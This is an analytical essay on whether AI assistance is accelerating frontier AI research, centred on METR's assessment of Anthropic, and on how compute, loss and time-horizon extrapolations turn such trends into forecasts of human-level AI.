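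METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

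Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence may well make a stronger case than the public evidence, as Mowshowitz believes, but the people who saw it were also very uncertain.

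Anthropic's statements don't settle the matter. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the threshold counts as met if the company either observes such progress or expects it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold. She reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

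If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates the increase.

Suppose better methods and more training compute normally contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments follows its old trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty in the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times as much labour. She settles on about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

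Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate of tenfold. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because Cotra's estimate depends on a simple formula and on METR being right about the cause.

### One speed-up per company?

nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for the change at Anthropic, which starts from the separate doublings of pace at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's came around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credits coding agents with it, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't have the same cause, namely reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, arriving a year later.

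According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic became the frontier because it started with a slightly steeper trend than OpenAI and doubled its pace later. If AI that does AI research had sped up the whole field after reasoning models had already done so, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, and nostalgebraist says it isn't.

This account would also explain METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. OpenAI sped up during METR's baseline period, so including its models raises the baseline pace and makes the recent increase look smaller. METR considers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

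Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

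Statements from METR and Anthropic give nostalgebraist's explanation some support. METR agrees that AI wasn't the only cause in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research. But Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's pace changed, so the explanation only works if the scale of the training arrived late, rather than the method. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and could check this, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

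Future data could help tell the explanations apart. After OpenAI's break, its scores followed a new, steeper line. If reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's break, Anthropic's scores should do the same. If the cause is AI that does AI research, and that AI keeps improving, the line should keep getting steeper unless ideas become harder to find at a matching rate.

Not every developer reports a speed-up. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that research as a whole had not sped up significantly. AI could still be contributing a lot. Each improvement may take more research than the last, in which case a developer needs a growing research effort just to keep a constant pace. AI could supply much of that growth without changing the trend. For the same reason, evidence that AI contributes a lot doesn't show that progress will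 speed up.

### Experiments, scale and judgement

Naam (2026) makes the related point in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that developers may need better AI just to maintain the pace. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure worked like r, today's loop would have an r between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the published estimates. The gap may exist partly because he uses data on how much AI helps now, whereas Eth and Davidson's r describes a world in which AI does all the research.

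Naam published the essay in September, before METR's assessment, and argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic would be more acceleration than he saw, but it wouldn't refute his main claim, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress for a while. He expects very rapid progress in any case, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

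Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines which objections still hold after METR's findings. He divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces more capable AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability scores has brought a large rise in useful labour.

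Compute could limit the second stage, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. On the strictest view, which Davidson has seen economists defend, the slower-growing input determines the pace of progress, so extra labour achieves little unless compute speeds up too. Anthropic's labour sped up while its compute did not, so if progress still doubled because of the labour, the strict view is wrong.

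Compute could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, a milder view that Davidson always found more plausible. Even Cotra's fairly generous formula has sharply diminishing returns. If experiments stay unchanged, a hundred times the labour speeds up the discovery of methods only tenfold.

METR's findings also leave open whether progress depends on methods that work only at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with model size, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep making gains like that. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as some evidence against the worry, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Anthropic's compute also grew throughout the period, so its experience can't show how fast methods would improve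 if that growth stopped.

Davidson's conclusion about the second stage depends on AI having caused the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic hasn't yet tested whether much more labour can double progress without more compute. Davidson recognises that someone who doubts AI's role should instead raise their estimate of the third stage, since the same research then produced more progress than expected. That is fair, but a large gain from adopting reinforcement learning is weak evidence of how often researchers will find something comparable.

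The remaining obstacle is judgement, because much of research is deciding which questions to ask and which results to trust. METR's twofold figure covers only well-specified tasks. Narayanan and his co-authors see a widening gap between how well AI does work that a computer can check and how well it does open-ended work. If AI could do half of all research tasks and people had to do the rest, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about sixfold in the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If extra work on one task could not make up for too little work on another, output could at most double.

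Davidson now considers accelerating progress somewhat more likely than before, but says it could still go either way. Even without acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic has already reached the bottom of that range while people still do the most important parts of the work.

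## What do these trends imply for when AI reaches human level?

Forecasters turn a trend into a date by choosing a threshold for human level, estimating how far today's models are from it, and dividing that distance by the speed of progress. They disagree about the threshold, the distance, and the speed, and "human level" can refer to several different achievements.

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines that impact more precisely as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. In *AI Timelines*, a debate from late 2023, three forecasters instead asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely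 remotely, a test that could be met without an economic boom.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines milestones by what a leading AI company would rather give up. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, describe an automated coder as AI so useful that the company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a superhuman AI researcher, one so good that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's highest milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

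A company could automate its research long before the economy grew ten times as fast, because that growth would also need factories, robots and willing customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes three dates: when a capable system exists, when it changes the physical world, and when people can no longer alter the outcome. Two forecasters whose dates are ten years apart may therefore agree about the technology but be predicting different events.

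### The same sum with different assumptions

As an illustration, suppose human level takes a million times the effective compute of today's best models. Suppose also that spending grows 2.5-fold a year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year (2.5 × 1.4 × 3), and the wait is

ln(1,000,000) / ln(10.5) = 5.9 years

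The table repeats the calculation for a nearer and a more distant threshold, and for less favourable trends.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10.5-fold | 2.9 years | 5.9 years | 8.8 years |
| Spending stays flat | 4.2-fold | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | 14 years |
| Spending stays flat and methods stall | 1.4-fold | 21 years | 41 years | 62 years |
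| S-curve with a ceiling at 100,000 times | 10.5-fold at first | 2.9 years | never | never |

A ceiling below the threshold matters a great deal, as the last row shows, but one above it causes surprisingly little delay. A logistic curve that levels off at ten million times today's effective compute reaches the million-fold mark less than three weeks after the pure exponential does. With a ceiling of two million times, the delay is still under four months. The earlier-slowing curve that best fitted Wagenvoort's historical data adds only about two months when the ceiling is ten million times.

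The second and third rows show a different kind of slowdown, in which an input stops growing long before any ceiling is reached. This can delay human-level AI by decades. The second row may be too optimistic, since methods might also improve more slowly on a flat budget.

### Cotra's compute threshold

Cotra's report used this kind of calculation, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra made several estimates of how much human-level AI would take, most of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain. These brain-based estimates differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another, much higher estimate counted all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution. She weighted the estimates by plausibility and calculated when someone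 would be able to afford enough effective compute.

Her report's median was in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, mainly because she lowered the threshold to AI that could automate AI research, which she thought could soon help build AI that did the rest.

The strange-looking thresholds mattered less than the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to a 2025 review by John Crox. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer, and she expected methods to improve by 30% a year, compared with 200% in the review. On a logarithmic scale, the faster improvement in methods accounts for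 about three-quarters of the gap between her forecast and the actual growth rate.

Cotra had based her estimate of how fast methods would improve mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, but assumed a slower pace. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on reducing the compute needed to reach a given score on a well-defined test, but could not yet do that for a transformative model because none existed. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the forecast.

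The threefold rate in Crox's review is uncertain. It is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for a fixed perplexity, but Patel and Han's experiments gave 1.9-fold a year. At the lower rate, effective compute would have grown about 6.8-fold a year, still nearly twice as fast as Cotra assumed.

Crox also put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added AI's contribution to research to Cotra's framework, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The thirteen-year shift came from faster growth and not from a new idea of what human level requires, so it shows how sensitive such forecasts are to growth rates. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now at the centre of the debate. Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the report was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs like the pace of algorithmic progress.

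### From loss to a date

In *Direct Approach*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set the threshold using the scaling law for loss instead of a comparison with brains. They ask how much compute a model needs before a trained expert cannot tell its work from a person's, even over a long text.

The loss L of a model exceeds the floor E because the model's predictions differ from the way people actually write. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely a person and the model are to produce any text, can use that difference to tell them apart. On average, each token shifts the judge's log-odds by about L − E. To reach odds of 9 to 1, the judge needs roughly

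K = ln 9 / (L − E)

tokens. If the model's loss is 0.1 above the floor, that is about 22 tokens. Real people are slower. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* assumes that they need about 53 times as many, or nearly 1,200 in this example.

Epoch AI's threshold for transformative AI is a model that can write scientific papers an expert can't distinguish from real ones. Epoch AI estimates that these papers would need to be between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens long (80% interval). At 21,000 tokens, the middle of that range on a log scale, the model's loss has to be within about 0.0055 of the lowest possible loss. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, training such a model takes around 10³⁴ FLOP with 2022 methods.

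That number is extremely sensitive to the chosen length. The removable loss shrinks with compute C roughly as C^(−0.15), so a text ten times as long requires about three million times the compute. The interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens therefore spans about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute. The figure for how slowly people judge adds several more orders of magnitude of uncertainty. It came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, who had no reliable data on it.

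The method's estimate is also closer to an upper bound than a best guess, because AI might do excellent research without being able to imitate a researcher's prose. Epoch AI allows for this by moving the whole range of requirements towards 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run in 2023. This lowers 10³⁴ FLOP to between 10³¹ and 10³². A forecaster in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* centres his estimate on about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

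When Epoch AI released the model in May 2023, its median date for transformative AI was 2036. Later revisions to the inputs moved the median to 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. The distribution has a long tail because the model limits spending and how much methods can improve. The chance of transformative AI rises to 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, but only to 91% by 2100. In most simulated futures, either effective compute passes the threshold within a few decades or growth slows first and the wait becomes very long. Epoch AI presents these dates as an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

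### Why no perplexity marks human level

Language models caught up with people at predicting text years ago, so we can't use that comparison to forecast when AI will reach human level. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from web pages and guessed each next token. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant.

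Practice hardly improved people's accuracy. Seven people each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap between people and models came from the unfamiliar way models split text into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens.

Accuracy ignores how confident a guess is, so the researchers also estimated human perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, so they showed people the real next token beside one suggested by a small model and asked how likely each was to be correct. From many comparisons, they estimated the probability that people gave to the real token. People again did worse than relatively small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate is rough because it uses only 120 passages and assumes that everyone has the same expectations,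 but the researchers judged the gap to be much larger than their likely error.

An earlier claim that people have a perplexity of 12, much better than GPT-3's 20.5 (lower is better), came from a long extrapolation. Its source was based on people's ratings of how human some sentences looked and did not measure how well they predicted text.

If human level meant predicting text as well as a person, AI would have reached it by 2019, when its time horizon on METR's tasks was two seconds. Predicting text well depends partly on knowledge that few jobs require, such as how often a rare surname appears on web pages. At the other extreme, if nobody could tell a model's writing from a person's, its loss would have to be very close to the floor. Models acquired almost all their useful abilities between these two values, but we can't tell from either one what loss a model needs to run a research project.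 We can't tell from OpenAI's chart either, because the company matched its loss levels to abilities in hindsight.

### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to connect with work. A forecaster picks a task length that would amount to automating a job and counts the doublings needed to reach it. The table starts from the 27 hours at 50% success that METR measured in November 2026. For 80% success it starts from six hours, in line with the ratio between the two horizons in METR's original study. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

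| Threshold | Doublings needed | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| One year, 50% success | 6.2 | late 2028 | mid-2030 | early 2034 |
| One year, 80% success | 8.4 | mid-2029 | late 2031 | 2036 |
| Three years, 80% success | 10 | late 2029 | 2032 | 2038 |

Disagreements about the threshold matter more if progress is slower. At the recent pace, AI would reach the hardest threshold a little over two years after the easiest, compared with more than eight years at the slowest pace.

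A ceiling again matters mainly if it is below the threshold. METR's data can't exclude a logistic curve that now doubles every 3.6 months and levels off at 270 hours. That curve reaches the one-month threshold in about a year, three months later than the exponential, but never reaches the other thresholds.

Growth might also be superexponential. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon at 80% success would reach three years in late 2028 instead of late 2029, and would reach every finite length by November 2029. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call disagreement over superexponential growth a major weakness of the method. They also doubt that anyone knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

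Even the starting point depends on the kind of work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. That puts the two kinds of work five or six doublings apart, or more than a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam estimates a much larger gap inside companies, which would make the dates for ordinary assignments even later.

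In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues explain that he had cut the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the doubling time stays constant, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. The faster pace saves a month and a half on each remaining doubling, or 15 months over ten doublings.

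### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

METR's report on Anthropic prompted a larger revision. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, all the contributors to the update forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

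They infer from METR's findings that using AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 times the old pace with AI, divided by 1.2 times the old pace without it). That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways.

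| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

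The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use the same company's data over about a year. The last one also assumes that METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration is right. The acceleration itself is better established. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the yearly rise in Anthropic's capability score went from about 15 points to about 29.

If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning explains the increase, the February date no longer has a basis. The first method is less affected, because it assumes that the recent pace will continue, whatever caused it. It also requires assumptions about how good AI's research judgement is now and how good it needs to be, and the evidence on open-ended work helps little with either.

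A result that had less than a 4% probability under a model should also reduce confidence in that model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledge that there may be errors but doubt that any would change the main result.

Cotra reads METR's report similarly. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028. He and the AI Futures Project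 therefore differ by about a year, and both expect very fast progress.

The group's best-known date, 2027, was also less firm than many readers assumed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

### Forecasters with later dates

Expert opinion has changed direction more often than the measured trends have. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of early AGI became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models, how scepticism followed in 2025, and how predictions of an imminent intelligence explosion suddenly returned in early 2026. Around that time, Astral Codex Ten put serious forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates came mostly from people who expected the current approach to fail.

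Some of the latest predicted dates for transformative AI come from superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. After a 2022 tournament called the XPT, they put the chance of it arriving by 2070 at 3.75%, and experts put it at 16%. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these answers with the results of running Epoch AI's model on the same people's forecasts of inputs such as spending and computing costs. The model gives 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'.

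So most of their scepticism didn't come from expecting the inputs to stop growing. They may have thought transformative AI needs far more compute than the model assumes, or something compute can't supply. Or they may not have worked out what their forecasts implied.

Those answers are now old, and forecasters of this kind have since done badly on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' view of the next year or two, but weaker evidence about 2070, because someone can underestimate every benchmark and still be right that the final threshold is very distant.

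### Is the disagreement about the curve or the threshold?

Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. Those in *AI Timelines* all answered the same question about remote jobs, and their medians were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They disagreed about how much better AI had to become, how fast it would improve, or both.

As a rough calculation, suppose effective compute starts at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and grows 10.5-fold a year. A contributor to *A proposed method for forecasting AI* puts the central estimate for transformative AI between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP and a reasonable upper bound at 10⁴⁰. If the trend continues, effective compute passes these levels in about 2028, 2033 and 2038, so an error of a factor of 100,000 in the threshold shifts the date by only five years. The same error shifts the date by eight years if spending stays flat,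 and by 34 years if methods stall as well.

But the exponential can't continue to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, because a single training run in 2038 would cost about $43 trillion, more than a third of the world's output in 2023. Epoch AI puts the limit on spending for one run between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year from the $61 million that Epoch AI estimates for 2023, it reaches the lower limit in about 2029, with effective compute around 10³¹ FLOP, and the upper limit in about 2034, with around 10³⁶ FLOP.

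So spending has to slow in almost the same range where the central estimates put the threshold. If the threshold is at the low end, AI reaches it while growth is still exponential, and the later shape of the curve hardly affects the date. If it is at the high end, the date depends mostly on how well methods and chips improve after spending slows. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but that the current approach might also reach its limits by then.

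Someone whose median forecast is after 2040 therefore has to expect a marked slowdown, a threshold beyond that upper bound, or an obstacle that more compute doesn't remove. The AI Futures Project's dates depend much less on where the curve flattens, because a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would arrive before most of the proposed limits took effect, while a tenfold rise in economic growth could come well after them.
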